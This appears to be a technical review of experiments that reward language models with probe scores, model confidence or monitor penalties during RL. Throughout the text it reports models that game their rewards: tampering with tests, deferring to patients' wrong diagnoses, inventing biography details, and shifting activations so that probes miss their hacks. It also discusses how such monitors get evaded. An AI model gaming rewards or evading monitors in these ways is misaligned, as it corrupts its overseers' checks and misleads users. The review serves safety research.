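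Yeung and Ramaswamy then ran RLOO for 100 steps with the probe score as the reward. Run A started from the model they had trained with the checking program, and run B started from the earlier fine-tuned model. They logged the checking program's results but did not use them in training.

| Step | Run A: probe score | Run A: accuracy | Run A: KL | Run B: probe score | Run B: accuracy | Run B: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
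| 0 | 0.452 | 0.572 | 0.00 | 0.471 | 0.298 | 0.00 |
| 20 | 0.561 | 0.582 | 0.08 | 0.863 | 0.190 | 0.15 |
| 40 | 0.687 | 0.528 | 0.23 | 0.957 | 0.215 | 0.28 |
| 60 | 0.947 | 0.385 | 0.26 | 0.990 | 0.203 | 0.29 |
| 99 | 0.991 | 0.321 | 0.37 | 0.990 | 0.166 | 0.54 |

In run A, the probe score rose from 0.45 to 0.99 while accuracy fell from 0.57 to 0.32. Accuracy held steady for the first 20 steps, and most of the drop came after step 40. Run B went wrong within 20 steps, probably because the probe had not been trained on that model's outputs.

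The actual loss of accuracy may be larger. In a separate test, run A's final model got 23.6% of its first answers right and run B's got 7.3%. The checking program gives 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for a wrong one in the right format, so the logged figures may be average scores, not accuracy. If every wrong answer in run B had the right format, the average would be 0.073 + 0.1 × 0.927 = 0.166, which matches the logged figure.

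The KL column has no unit. One way to check what it could mean is to treat each probe score as the chance that a coin lands heads. Over run A this chance rises from 0.452 to 0.991. If the probe had read every text through the same fixed model, the data-processing inequality would require the divergence between whole outputs to be at least

0.991·ln(0.991/0.452) + 0.009·ln(0.009/0.548) = 0.74 nats,

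twice the reported 0.37. For run B the minimum is 0.70, against a reported 0.54. The column is therefore more likely an average per token, in which case a 200-token answer would diverge by 74 nats in run A.

Representation drift in the model that supplied the activations could also have contributed to the rise in the score. Yeung and Ramaswamy describe this model as a frozen reference, but they reloaded it from the latest checkpoint in each round. Scoring the final texts with the original model would have separated the effect of drift from the effect of changes in the text.

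They don't state how many random seeds they used, but according to their appendix they did two probe-reward runs in total, one from each starting point. The collapse is too large to be sampling noise, but we can tell little from two runs about how much its timing varies. They also didn't repeat the RL experiment on the larger model.

### What the probe was rewarding

The outputs of run B suggest what went wrong. In one problem, the goal is to make 62 from 97, 11 and 46. The model trained with the checking program correctly answers 97 − 46 + 11. The run B model starts with "Let me analyze this step by step" but ends with (97 − 11) − (46 − 97), which uses 97 twice and equals 137.

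Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven kinds of stylistic marker in the reasoning, such as "therefore", numbered steps and claims to have verified the result. In the model trained with the checking program, the count correlated with correctness at 0.32, so a probe could learn to treat style as evidence of correctness. The average count was 4.3 in run B, compared with 2.0 in that model. Every output in run B had at least three markers, and the count's correlation with correctness was 0.03.

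Style is a plausible explanation, but the analysis leaves some doubt. It doesn't compare run B with its own starting model, so it doesn't show how much the style changed during the run. The reported figures also imply that before probe training, about 17% of correct answers and 12.5% of wrong ones had three or more markers, a fairly small difference. Adding or removing the markers while keeping the arithmetic the same, then measuring the probe score, would settle the question. Length may be another weakness, since *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that last-token logistic probes are very sensitive to it.

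Two further runs combined the probe with the checking program. The first multiplied the program's value by the probe score, so a wrong answer could earn at most 0.1, and any correct answer with a probe score above 0.1 earned more than any wrong answer. First-answer accuracy was 61.1%, compared with 58.3% for training with the program alone. This gain is not statistically significant if the analysis uses one answer per problem (p ≈ 0.18).

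The second run sampled eight answers per prompt and trained only on the four with the highest probe scores. The reward was still the program's verdict. Accuracy was 59.8%, again not a significant gain. The average number of answers per output fell from 1.83 to 0.91. Yeung and Ramaswamy describe this as committing early and getting it right, but an average of 0.91 means that at least 9% of the outputs contained no answer.

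They also propose using the probe only to calculate the baseline in RLOO. The advantage would be the program's reward for an answer minus the average probe score of the other answers to that prompt. Because this baseline doesn't depend on the answer being scored, it leaves the expected update unchanged, although a poor probe would make the update noisier. They wrote the code but didn't run the comparison.

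From these results, they conclude that outcomes improve as the probe contributes less to the training signal. Their experiments don't isolate that factor, because both successful runs also had an exact check of correctness. There is usually no such check for honesty, which is the main reason to want a probe.

### A direction that predicts without causing

The Countdown results illustrate how a direction that predicts correctness without causing it can make steering ineffective and RL harmful. Steering adds the direction to the activations, which has little effect if the later layers make little use of it. RL searches for outputs that score highly on the probe, and the model can raise that score by changing anything the direction responds to, such as its style.

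Yeung and Ramaswamy also claim that RL made the probe direction causal. They repeated the steering test on run A's final model. At α = 1, accuracy was 25.3% with the probe direction and 17.0% with a random direction. With a second direction, which also predicted correctness but hadn't been in the reward, accuracy was 1.5 points lower than with a random one.

The evidence for this claim is weak. With 97 partly completed answers, the difference of 8.3 points has a standard error of 5.8. The reported accuracies are all multiples of 1/194, which suggests two completions per answer, and treating these as independent reduces the standard error to 4.1. The difference is 1.4 to 2 standard errors from zero, and it is the largest difference among the three strengths tested. At α = 2, the probe direction did 5 points worse than the random one. In the original test, a difference of 7 points with the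 opposite sign was counted as no effect.

Run A's model had an accuracy of 23.7% without steering, so steering with the probe direction improved it by only 1.6 points. Most of the 8.3-point difference between the probe and random directions came from the random direction lowering accuracy to 17.0%. A better test would use many more problems and several random directions, and compare every result with the unsteered model.

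### A persona vector in the reward

Another project from the same Stanford course shows that a direction can work well for steering and still fail as a reward. The student used a persona vector, the difference in mean activations between responses written under sycophantic and non-sycophantic instructions. Adding this vector, multiplied by two, to layer 20 of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model raised a language-model judge's sycophancy score from 4 to 90 out of 100, and the text remained coherent.

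The RL task consisted of multiple-choice questions in which the user claims to believe the wrong answer. In one version, the reward was 1 for a correct answer, minus one hundredth of the judge's rating of how far the response deferred to the user. After 200 GRPO steps, the judge's rating had fallen by 4.4 points with one seed and 7.5 with another. But the reading along the persona vector had risen by about a tenth of a standard deviation, which would indicate slightly more sycophancy, not less.

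The student then added the persona-vector reading to the reward as a second penalty. The reading fell by 2.76 units, or 1.24 standard deviations, while the judge's score fell by only 1.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The two terms had such different ranges that lowering the reading by one standard deviation raised the reward as much as reducing the judge's score from 100 to 0, so training mainly lowered the reading. This was one run with one set of reward weights, and different weights might have lowered both scores.

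The result is also relevant to the dispute about activations, which can evidently shift in the rewarded direction even when the reward isn't calculated from them. During training, the student calculated the reading with the original model, so the reward depended only on the text. On the final responses, the reading had fallen by 2.01 units when calculated with the original model and by 2.76 when calculated with the trained model. The extra 0.75 couldn't have affected the reward, but it was in the same direction as the rewarded change. A side effect of learning to write different text fits this setup better than the student's explanation, which is that the model changed its own processing to help satisfy the probe.

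### Rewarding a model's own confidence

Several groups have used a model's confidence as the reward instead of a trained probe's score. Confidence is also an internal signal that stands in for what people want, in this case correctness. It can be calculated from the model's token probabilities or from agreement among its answers, so it requires no labelled examples.

*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) rewarded two 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models for more certain predictions, and their accuracy on mathematics problems rose along with their confidence. In longer experiments, the gains later reversed.

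In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems. One reward was 1 for answers that matched the majority of the model's samples and 0 for the rest. At first, training on this reward worked as well as training on the correct answers, or slightly better. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Nearly every run eventually deteriorated, across five kinds of confidence reward and many settings. Even with the most stable settings, runs collapsed at around 1,000 steps.

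Their analysis shows how training on majority votes makes the majority answer more likely. Let p be the probability of that answer. If a round of training reaches the optimum under a KL penalty with weight β relative to the previous round's model, it multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by e^(1/β). With β = 1, a majority answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, 83% and 93% over three rounds, whether or not it is correct. If the penalty were relative to the original model instead, and the majority answer didn't change, its probability would stay at 64% after the first round.

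He and colleagues also trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, this time rewarding the probability of the whole response. In 22 cases, training only made the model more confident, without changing whether its preferred answer was correct. In the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong. Training on problems the model mostly got wrong could still improve its answers to other problems, if its confidence on those other problems favoured the correct answer. They also report that training on small datasets avoided the collapse.

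How training failed depended on the formula for confidence. When the reward was the product of the token probabilities, answers became shorter, because each extra token makes the product smaller. Rewards based on average entropy, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, led to repetitive text, because repeated words are easy to predict. Training deteriorated more slowly with majority voting and with self-certainty, which measures how far the next-token probabilities are from uniform.

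The reversal came sooner on programming problems. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model without a KL penalty. Accuracy peaked at 16.6% at step 30 with a reward for low token entropy, and at 15.1% at step 50 with a reward for the average log-probability of the response's tokens. With self-certainty as the reward, accuracy had fallen to 9.3% by step 200. With real test results as the reward, it reached 15.4% at step 100 and was still improving.

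Response length fell sharply under every confidence reward Jin and colleagues tested, from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100. Some of the early gain in accuracy may have come from the evaluation's limit of 8,192 tokens, since shorter responses are more likely to finish within it. At step 80, with a limit of 16,000 tokens, the two entropy-based rewards gave accuracies of 14.0% and 14.7%, compared with 17.9% for training on test results. *Two is better than one* (2026) found that responses shrank even further, to templates of about 100 tokens, when self-certainty was the only reward.

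Step counts from different experiments aren't directly comparable, because the learning rates, batch sizes and tasks differ. An honesty probe also has an advantage over confidence. Its training labels come from outside the model, so it can give a low score to an answer the model is sure of. But Yeung and Ramaswamy's probe had accurate labels and an AUROC of 0.98, and run A still lost much of its accuracy between steps 40 and 60.

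## Ways to give a probe less influence over training

In the Countdown experiments, accuracy collapsed when the probe score was the whole reward, but it held up when the probe only filtered answers or multiplied a reward from an exact checker. Most training includes some reward for doing the task, even if that reward has loopholes, so a developer can use a probe just to catch answers that earn the task reward dishonestly. How much the model then learns to evade the probe depends on what the developer does with the flagged answers and which copy of the model the probe reads.

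### Penalties, screening and frozen readers

In these designs the probe usually measures something unwanted, such as deception, so a high score is bad. A graded penalty reduces the reward in proportion to the score. A thresholded penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward only when an answer scores above a cutoff. Screening drops flagged answers from the update, so the update neither reinforces nor discourages them directly.

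Suppose a coding task gives a reward of 3.5 for a correct program and 0.5 for one that runs but fails the tests, and a model can also get 3.5 by tampering with the tests. The model gives the four answers below to one prompt. Each penalty has a weight of 3, and the cutoff is 0.5. The last three columns show the advantages before GRPO divides them by the group's standard deviation.

| Answer | Task reward | Probe score | Graded penalty | Thresholded penalty | Screening |
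|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program | 3.5 | 0.2 | +1.5 | +1.5 | +1.0 |
| Tampering, caught | 3.5 | 0.9 | −0.6 | −1.5 | dropped |
| Tampering, missed | 3.5 | 0.4 | +0.9 | +1.5 | +1.0 |
| Honest failure | 0.5 | 0.3 | −1.8 | −1.5 | −2.0 |

All three designs reinforce tampering that the probe misses. The gap between the missed and caught versions is largest under the thresholded penalty, at 3 points, compared with 1.5 under the graded penalty. Screening gives the missed version an advantage of 1 and neither reinforces nor penalizes the caught one.

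The graded penalty has its own weakness, because it rewards lower probe scores on both sides of the cutoff, so a model can increase its reward through many small changes. On a hard problem where every program runs but fails, the task rewards are all equal and the advantages depend entirely on the probe. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards then makes tiny differences in probe score count as much as large ones.

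Developers can add a frozen reader to any of these designs. The reader scores each answer with a copy of the original model, which requires an extra pass through that copy for every answer.

### Three environments with loopholes

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared penalties with screening in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They built three environments in which the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B learns to exploit a flaw in the reward without being prompted or fine-tuned to do so.

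The first environment uses programming problems and gives the same rewards of 3.5 and 0.5 points as the example. The prompt names the function that will run the tests, so a program can replace the real tests by defining its own function with that name. In the second, the model answers patients' medical questions. It gets 1 point for agreeing with a physician's reference answer, and half a point if it is wrong but agrees with a diagnosis the patient has suggested. Half of the suggested diagnoses are wrong. In the third, the model writes short biographies and is rewarded for the number of factual claims, the share of them that a Wikipedia article supports, and the quality of the writing. The number of claims counts double, and the model learns to invent details.

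Every experiment used ten random seeds, 256 answers per step, 400 steps (200 for biographies) and a KL penalty weight of only 0.001. Two kinds of monitor were used to detect reward hacking: a probe trained on examples from other tasks (data on deception, for the coding environment) and a language-model judge with 235 billion parameters. The probe was applied to the model being trained, not to a frozen copy. A run counted as hacking if hacks came to outnumber correct answers or if the model degenerated, meaning its accuracy fell below half its original level.

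Without a monitor, the model hacked the reward in all ten coding runs. It still did so in most runs with a thresholded penalty equal to the reward for a correct solution, whether the monitor was the judge or the probe. Final accuracy was slightly higher than the untrained model's with the judge and slightly lower with the probe.

These runs also bear on the dispute over whether RL puts pressure on activations. Wong and colleagues measured representation drift by scoring the same text with the trained model's activations and with the original model's, then subtracting the original's score from the trained model's. A negative number means the trained model's activations make its answers look more innocent. In the runs with a probe penalty, drift averaged −0.24 (95% confidence interval −0.37 to −0.12). It was concentrated at layer 22, the layer the probe read, with some at layer 18. Probes at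 one earlier layer and two later ones showed no such fall. A general side effect of training would probably have appeared at more layers, so the reward does seem to have shaped the activations, contrary to what Taufeeque and colleagues found.

A frozen reader, which applies the probe to the original model's activations, would probably not have stopped the hacking in the runs with a probe penalty. In all of these runs, hacking first spread through answers that the probe misread even with the original model's activations. The drift, which a frozen reader would have blocked, came later, when hacking was already dominant.

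### How strong the signal should be

To compare designs on one scale, Wong and colleagues define *monitor reward dominance* as

average over the first 20 steps of |r_monitor| / (|r_format| + |r_correct|),

where r_monitor is the penalty, r_format the reward for code that compiles and r_correct the reward for passing the tests. The first 20 steps come before any hacking, so the ratio describes the design and not the model's response to it. Suppose every program compiles and 20% pass, for an average task reward of 1.1. A thresholded penalty of 3 that hits 5% of answers averages 0.15, and dominance is about 0.14. A graded penalty with a weight of 6 and an average probe score of 0.3 averages 1.8, which gives a dominance of 1.6. In the second case the monitor is a bigger part of the reward than the task.

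The experiments varied the probe's influence over training in three ways. They used graded penalties, thresholded penalties or screening. They set the penalty's weight to 0.5, 1 or 2 times the reward for a correct solution. They also set the probe's cutoff to flag 1%, 5% or 10% of the harmless answers in its validation data.

Higher dominance was associated with less hacking (correlation −0.65). Light or infrequent penalties had almost no effect. In those runs, the model didn't have to evade the monitor first, because hacking earned enough reward even with an occasional penalty.

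For probes, higher dominance also went with more drift, though the correlation was only −0.24 (the average drift is also −0.24, by coincidence). Dominance accounts for about 42% of the variation in hacking and 6% of the variation in drift, based on the squared correlations. These figures aren't quite comparable, since the first appears to use averages over seeds and the second individual runs, which are noisier. Still, the evidence that a strong signal suppresses hacking is much better than the evidence that it causes drift.

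The strongest setting, a graded penalty at twice the reward for a correct solution, failed differently. 40% of runs degenerated, typically because the model wrote short, valid programs that got low probe scores but made no attempt at the problem. This is an extreme case of the weakness of graded penalties on hard problems. Average drift in the runs that collapsed while training against a probe was −0.62.

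Screening with a probe eliminated the drift but not the hacking, which continued through text that the probe got wrong from the start. Screening with the judge didn't help.

Even perfect labels weren't enough. When Wong and colleagues screened out every true hack, four of ten runs still ended up hacking. They count an answer as a hack only if it tampers with the tests and its solution is wrong. A correct program that also tampers with the tests therefore passes the filter and earns the full reward, which reinforces the tampering. A penalty would push back whenever the solution was wrong, while screening only ignores those cases. For this reason they recommend combining screening with a low cutoff that also catches borderline answers, at the cost of discarding many harmless ones. (Filtering repeatedly over many rounds raises a separate problem, which belongs with quantilization.)

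Penalizing every answer that scores above a low cutoff can weaken the probe. In one run, a probe flagged about 60% of answers at the start, all of them false alarms because the model never hacked. By the end of training, it flagged almost nothing. Drift had reached about −0.2, and when Wong and colleagues tested the probe on stored examples of hacking, it caught 48% of them, down from 89%. In learning to avoid undeserved penalties, the model had made the probe worse at detecting real hacks. The outputs looked fine throughout, so checking them would not have revealed the problem.

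### Random and systematic errors

A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how well it would work. To find out why, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors with 90%, 70% or 50% accuracy by randomly flipping some of the true labels. The simulated monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy suppressed hacking and protected performance at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate before training.

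Expected reward is part of the explanation. With a 90% accurate monitor and a penalty of 3, a successful hack earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average. If the model solves 35% of problems honestly, an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 = 1.55, minus 0.3 for false alarms, which leaves 1.25, more than hacking earns. At 70% accuracy, hacking still earns more, at 1.4 compared with 0.65 for honesty. The 70% monitor's result therefore mostly reflects how badly the real monitors did. The two rewards are equal at an accuracy of 82.5%.

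Accuracy also doesn't measure whether the model can learn to evade a monitor. It can't if the errors are random, because every hack has the same 90% chance of a penalty, however the model writes it. A real monitor might also catch 90% of hacks but always miss one particular kind, which makes up the remaining 10%. Suppose hacks of that kind earn 3.5 and all others earn 0.5. If training is idealized as exponential tilting, λ = 2 multiplies the odds of the missed kind by e⁶, or about 400. Its share of all hacks rises from 10% to 98%, and the monitor's detection rate falls from 90% to 2%. With random errors, the detection rate stays at 90% for any λ.

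A probe's average accuracy is a poor measure of how safe it is to use in training. A probe with 99% accuracy can be less safe than one with 85% if its rare errors all share a feature that the model can learn to produce.

Two language-model judges had similar accuracy on validation data, 85.7% for the 235-billion-parameter Qwen judge and 85.2% for GLM 5.1, a larger model. But models trained against the GLM judge solved 19.4% of test problems, while those trained against the Qwen judge solved 12.7%. The larger judge's errors were apparently harder to exploit, although Wong and colleagues call for tests with more judges before anyone relies on this.

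Averaging several monitors could help if their errors are uncorrelated, but the evidence isn't encouraging for judges of the same type. In three training runs against the Qwen judge, its accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. Averaging the judges would not have removed the errors they shared.

Training a probe on more relevant data helped suppress hacking, but it prevented drift only when the model repeated nearly the same training that had produced the probe's examples. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on hacks from three earlier runs. When they repeated those runs with the same seeds and used the new probe as a penalty, there was no hacking or drift. With seven new seeds, which mainly changed the order of the training problems, the probe still suppressed hacking, but drift averaged −0.32 and the probe was no longer hard to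 evade.

### What better settings achieved

The reward for honest work can matter as much as the monitor. When easier coding problems raised the untrained model's starting performance from 20% to 49%, only 60% of unmonitored runs hacked, and those that did started about 70 steps later on average. Another 400 steps of training made no significant difference, so the easier problems seem to have prevented some hacking, not just delayed it. This fits the calculation that each extra 10 percentage points in the honest success rate adds 0.3 to the expected reward for an honest attempt.

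Wong and colleagues then applied their findings to the other two environments. They used easier problems, lower cutoffs and a more capable judge, and switched the probe from penalties to screening.

| Environment and monitor | Original settings | Improved settings (change in hacking rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, probe | no reduction | −22.4 points |
| Medical, judge | some reduction | −23.2 points |
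| Biography, probe | no reduction | −9 points |
| Biography, judge | no reduction | −86.2 points |

The changes are relative to training without a monitor. In the medical environment, both monitors reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the loophole. Performance fell by 1.2 points with the probe and did not fall with the judge. The probe worked even though it was a poor detector. At its lower cutoff, it caught 75% of the sycophantic answers in a test set but also flagged 48% of the harmless ones. Screening out so much good data wastes computation, but penalizing it would do more harm.

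This approach stops working with the biography probe, which caught 68% of hallucinations in its test data but only about 30% of the hacks that emerged during training. The judge did much better, but the share of supported claims was still 0.32, compared with 0.49 for a model trained without the loophole and 0.11 for one trained without a monitor. Wong and colleagues conclude that no method fully prevented hacking without affecting performance. All of these results come from one small model, and the experimenters knew the loophole in each environment in advance, which developers usually don't.

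### Reward from a frozen copy

The best evidence for rewarding a model through a probe comes from *Features as Rewards*, in which Prasad and colleagues taught a model to correct its own factual errors. Besides the frozen copy, several rules limit what the model can gain from a high probe score.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, first labelled about 5 million claims from the original model's answers and then graded the model's attempts to repair the unsupported ones. The probes learned to predict these labels. The correction probe alone had 489,260 graded examples from the task it would later reward. During training, a repair gets −0.2 points if it is illegible or badly formatted, and 0 if it is vague or its text doesn't match the action the model said it was taking. Only the remaining repairs get a probe score, clipped to between 0.1 and 0.95. Raising a score from 0.95 to 0.99 therefore adds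 no reward, so the model has no incentive to reach the extreme scores where a probe is least reliable.

Corrections that lack specific detail can earn at most 0.65, the same limit as for retractions. Retractions are easier because the model only has to withdraw a claim, not replace it. Their reward includes an automatic handicap that grows whenever they make up more than 40% of valid repairs. The handicap turned out to be necessary. Before training, the model corrected 4% of the hallucinations that the probes caught and properly retracted 13%. By step 60, it was correcting under 3% and retracting 50%. After 360 steps, it corrected 17% and retracted 36%.

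The KL penalty had a weight of 0.02, twenty times the weight Wong and colleagues used. At step 192, the current model replaced the original as the reference for this penalty, so nothing tied the model directly to its starting point after that. Each step used 32,768 repairs of about 180 tokens each, for a total of about 2 billion tokens over the run.

The headline result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations. This is for the whole system, with the probes still running and choosing among 32 candidate repairs for each flagged claim. Prasad and colleagues divide it into three parts, and their data, averaged over three seeds, give the corresponding number of hallucinations per answer:

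| Stage | Reduction | Hallucinations left per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | | 17.5 |
| Trained model on its own | 10 points | 15.8 |
| Repairs inserted into the answer as the model writes | 35 points | 9.6 |
| Hallucinations that the repairs resolve | 13 points | 7.4 |

The largest part of the reduction, 35 points, comes from showing the model its own repairs, which leads it to make fewer false claims in the rest of the answer. Much of this effect doesn't require RL. With the same probes and inserted repairs, but only one candidate repair per claim, the same formula gives a reduction of about 31% for the untrained model and 57% for the trained one. Training adds about 26 points, and choosing among 32 candidates adds about one more.

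Only the first 10 points are a lasting change in what the model writes without help. They are also the most interesting, because the training rewarded only repairs, not the original answers, so some of what the model learned about fixing errors evidently carried over to avoiding them.

### Tests for exploitation

The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original model, so it didn't reduce its hallucinations by saying less. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Scores on ten standard benchmarks hardly changed, apart from a 2-point drop on MMLU.

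Prasad and colleagues also ran the reward probes on the trained model's own activations. The probes selected repairs as good as those they selected with the frozen copy. If training had caused harmful drift, the selections should have got worse. They made this comparison with one seed.

Using the probes to choose among the untrained model's repairs raised the share of caught hallucinations that the model corrected or properly retracted from 17% with one candidate to 34% with 256, with no sign of a decline as candidates were added. Picking one of 256 candidates produces a KL divergence from the untrained model of at most ln 256 ≈ 5.5 nats, and the probes' errors weren't a serious problem over that range.

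Gemini 2.5 Pro did most of the grading in these tests as well as the labelling for the probes, which is the tests' weak point. If it systematically marks some kind of false claim as true, the probes will have learned the same error, and the evaluation won't reveal it. Prasad and colleagues checked many labels by hand, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

The results contain one clear case of a model learning the reward instead of the goal. The probes flag a true claim about once per answer. Before training, the model stood by such claims 37% of the time, but this fell to less than 1% by step 96 and practically never happened by the end. The reward rules give no points for maintaining a claim, so the model learned to concede every time. Conceding was usually right, since at least 85% of the flagged claims were false, and the 58% figure already subtracts the errors this causes. Still,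 a model that gives up true claims whenever challenged isn't more honest in that respect. Freezing the reader can't correct this because the problem is in the reward rules.

The frozen copy's contribution to the difference between this experiment and the failed penalties in the coding environment is unknown, because neither project trained the same model once with a frozen reader and once with a live one. The two also differ in many other ways. Prasad and colleagues had far more labelled data from the task itself and a stronger KL penalty, and their model could earn a high reward by doing what they wanted. They think it plausible that further optimization would eventually make evasion easier than good repairs.

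### The debate over training on internals

Many people in AI safety regard any use of a model's internals in training as dangerous. In the discussion thread *goodfire and training on interpretability*, one contributor describes the classic scenario, nicknamed "the most forbidden technique". Developers detect bad thoughts in a model's activations and penalize them. The model learns to have the same thoughts in a form that the detector misses, so it is no safer and the detector no longer works.

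Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and co-advised the work by Wong and colleagues, argues that researchers should study training on a model's internals anyway. All training optimizes some proxy for good behaviour, and he sees no reason in principle to allow proxies based on outputs but forbid those based on internals. Which proxies fail under optimization is an empirical question. Training on internals might also help with goals that are hard to specify from behaviour alone, such as getting a model to do the right thing for the right reason rather than only because it knows it is in training.

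Nanda argues that gradient descent tends to take the easiest route to a higher reward, so a probe doesn't need to be as robust when the model can also earn the reward by behaving well. Evading the probe then only has to be harder than behaving well. If evasion is the only route, the probe has to withstand every evasion the model can find. The two sets of experiments are consistent with this. In the factuality experiment the model could make a good repair, while many of the coding problems were too hard for it to solve honestly, and easier problems led to less hacking.

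Critics reply that developers need at least one detector that is never used in training. If they train on a model's outputs, they can still check its written reasoning, and if they train on that too, they can check the activations. If they also train on the activations, they have no earlier stage left to check. When bad internals disappear after training against them, the model may just have hidden them. These critics also expect AI companies to use any method that seems to work until somebody proves that it causes concealment, and think the companies should instead have to show that it doesn't.

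Nanda answers that a model's internals can be tested in many ways, so if training defeats a linear probe, a nonlinear probe or a probe for another concept may still work. He also doubts that current interpretability tools are reliable enough to serve as the final test. He is more worried about repeatedly retraining the probe during training, for example every 100 steps, because this rewards the model for becoming hard to probe at all. If the probe is frozen, he thinks someone could probably train a new one afterwards. One objection is that if the model's representations shift in a way that a new linear probe can follow, they might well do so again after each retraining, in which case retraining would add little risk.

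In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, co-founder Tom McGrath proposes a broader programme of using interpretability to see what a model would learn from each training example and then choosing which parts it should keep. In his example, a model trained on arithmetic written in pirate style gets better at arithmetic and also picks up the style, and the developer might want only the better arithmetic. Removing the pirate direction from each update fails because the model learns to represent the style another way. McGrath therefore wants methods that don't work against gradient descent. He presents the frozen reader as one such method that has kept working over billions of tokens of RL.

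The main objection to this programme is that choosing among the parts of an update only works if the developers understand all of them. Otherwise, the selection pressure moves into whatever they have mislabelled or failed to notice. In a small example of this, the run in which drift grew without any hacking, the outputs showed no sign of trouble, and the change was in activations that nobody would have checked unless they were looking for drift.

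In reply, McGrath proposes guiding training with fast methods, such as probes and sparse autoencoders (networks that break activations down into many separate features), and testing the finished model with slower, more thorough ones. He concedes that the most successful tools share assumptions about how models represent concepts, so one kind of concealment could defeat several of them. He also concedes that all such solutions are still hypothetical, and he would want extensive tests before anyone used them on a frontier model.

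The experiments by Wong and colleagues offer an early, partial test of such a division, though that wasn't their purpose. Drift at the penalized layer hardly affected probes at distant layers, so a second probe at one of those layers could have served as an independent check on the activations. But hacks that got past one judge also got past three others, and a probe at any layer may share the errors that let misleading text through. Separate tools may therefore protect better against changes in a model's activations than against changes in what it writes.

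The contributor to the discussion thread takes a middle position, holding that some ways of connecting interpretability to a reward would make alignment problems worse, that others might be safe, and that a theory to tell them apart would be worth developing. For now, developers have only a rough and disputed ranking, in which backpropagation through the probe is riskiest, followed by RL on a live probe and then RL with a frozen reader.

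## KL budgets and early stopping

Developers can limit how far training moves the model from its original outputs, or end the run before the probe's score stops tracking honesty, whichever copy of the model the probe reads. Lambert describes a KL divergence penalty as the most popular form of regularization in RL from human feedback as of 2026. How much the penalty protects against Goodharting depends on the probe's errors and on what the original model was already likely to write.

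### The penalized objective

Let s(y) be the probe score of an answer y, π₀ the original model and π the model in training. Training with a KL penalty maximizes

E_π[s(y)] − β·KL(π‖π₀),

where a larger β keeps the model closer to the original. To find the optimum, imagine moving a tiny amount of probability from answer b to answer a. The average score changes in proportion to s(a) − s(b), and the KL divergence in proportion to ln r(a) − ln r(b), where r(y) = π(y)/π₀(y) is the density ratio. At the optimum no such move helps, so for every pair of answers

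s(a) − s(b) = β·(ln r(a) − ln r(b)).

This means that ln r(y) equals s(y)/β plus a constant, or π(y) ∝ π₀(y)·exp(s(y)/β), which is an exponential tilt with λ = 1/β.

A KL penalty subtracts β from the objective for each nat of divergence but doesn't limit the total. At the optimum, the average score rises by β per additional nat, so the final divergence depends on the scores. In the example where score = value + error, β = 0.5 leads to a divergence of 4 nats. If we double every score, which doesn't change the ranking of the answers, the same β leads to 16 nats.

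A hard cap keeps the model's KL divergence from the original below K nats. The optimum under this cap is also a tilt, with λ as large as K allows, so rescaling the scores doesn't change it. Developers can also run RL without a penalty and stop when the measured divergence reaches K. The resulting model usually scores lower than the tilt would, because some of its divergence comes from changes that don't affect the score.

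The earlier example of RL on a probe score shows how much the result can depend on the size of the KL penalty. Half of the original model's answers are honest, but one in a thousand is false and gets the highest score. With β = 0.1, the optimum is 0.67 nats from the original model and 98% of its answers are honest. With β = 0.05, it is 0.98 nats away and 90% are honest. With β = 0.025, it is 5.6 nats away and only 14% are honest. A cap of 1 nat would limit the false, top-scoring answers to about 10%, but to choose that cap, the developer would need to know how common they are in the original model.

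Many KL penalties are too weak to act as a limit. In the coding experiments by Wong, Engels and Nanda, β was 0.001 and the reward for a correct program was 3 points higher than for a failed one. If the penalty applied to whole answers, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of a correct program over a failed one by e³⁰⁰⁰. Such a penalty may steady the updates, but in practice the number of training steps determines how far the model moves.

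### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied when a KL limit protects the true goal. They write the score as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. Whether the limit protects V depends on how often extreme errors occur. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x falls more slowly than every exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0, and light-tailed otherwise.

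If the score is heavy-tailed under the original model, then for any target M and any budget ε, some policy has an average score above M and a KL divergence below ε. Such a policy can be built by raising the probability of scoring above a high threshold t to c/t, for a constant c. Answers above the threshold then add at least c to the average. The KL divergence is roughly (c/t)·ln(1/q), where q is the original probability of exceeding t. In a heavy-tailed distribution, ln(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t rises.

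For a numerical case, suppose an answer's error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for x of 1 or more, and is independent of its honesty. With c = 10, we can apply the construction to the errors:

| Threshold t | Answers above t, before | Answers above t, after | Rise in average score | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 14.9 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 15.0 | 0.15 |
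| 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 0.01% | 15.0 | 0.0024 |

Average honesty doesn't change, because the construction selects on the error alone. If the score were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a KL budget of 0.0024 nats could raise its average by at most 0.07.

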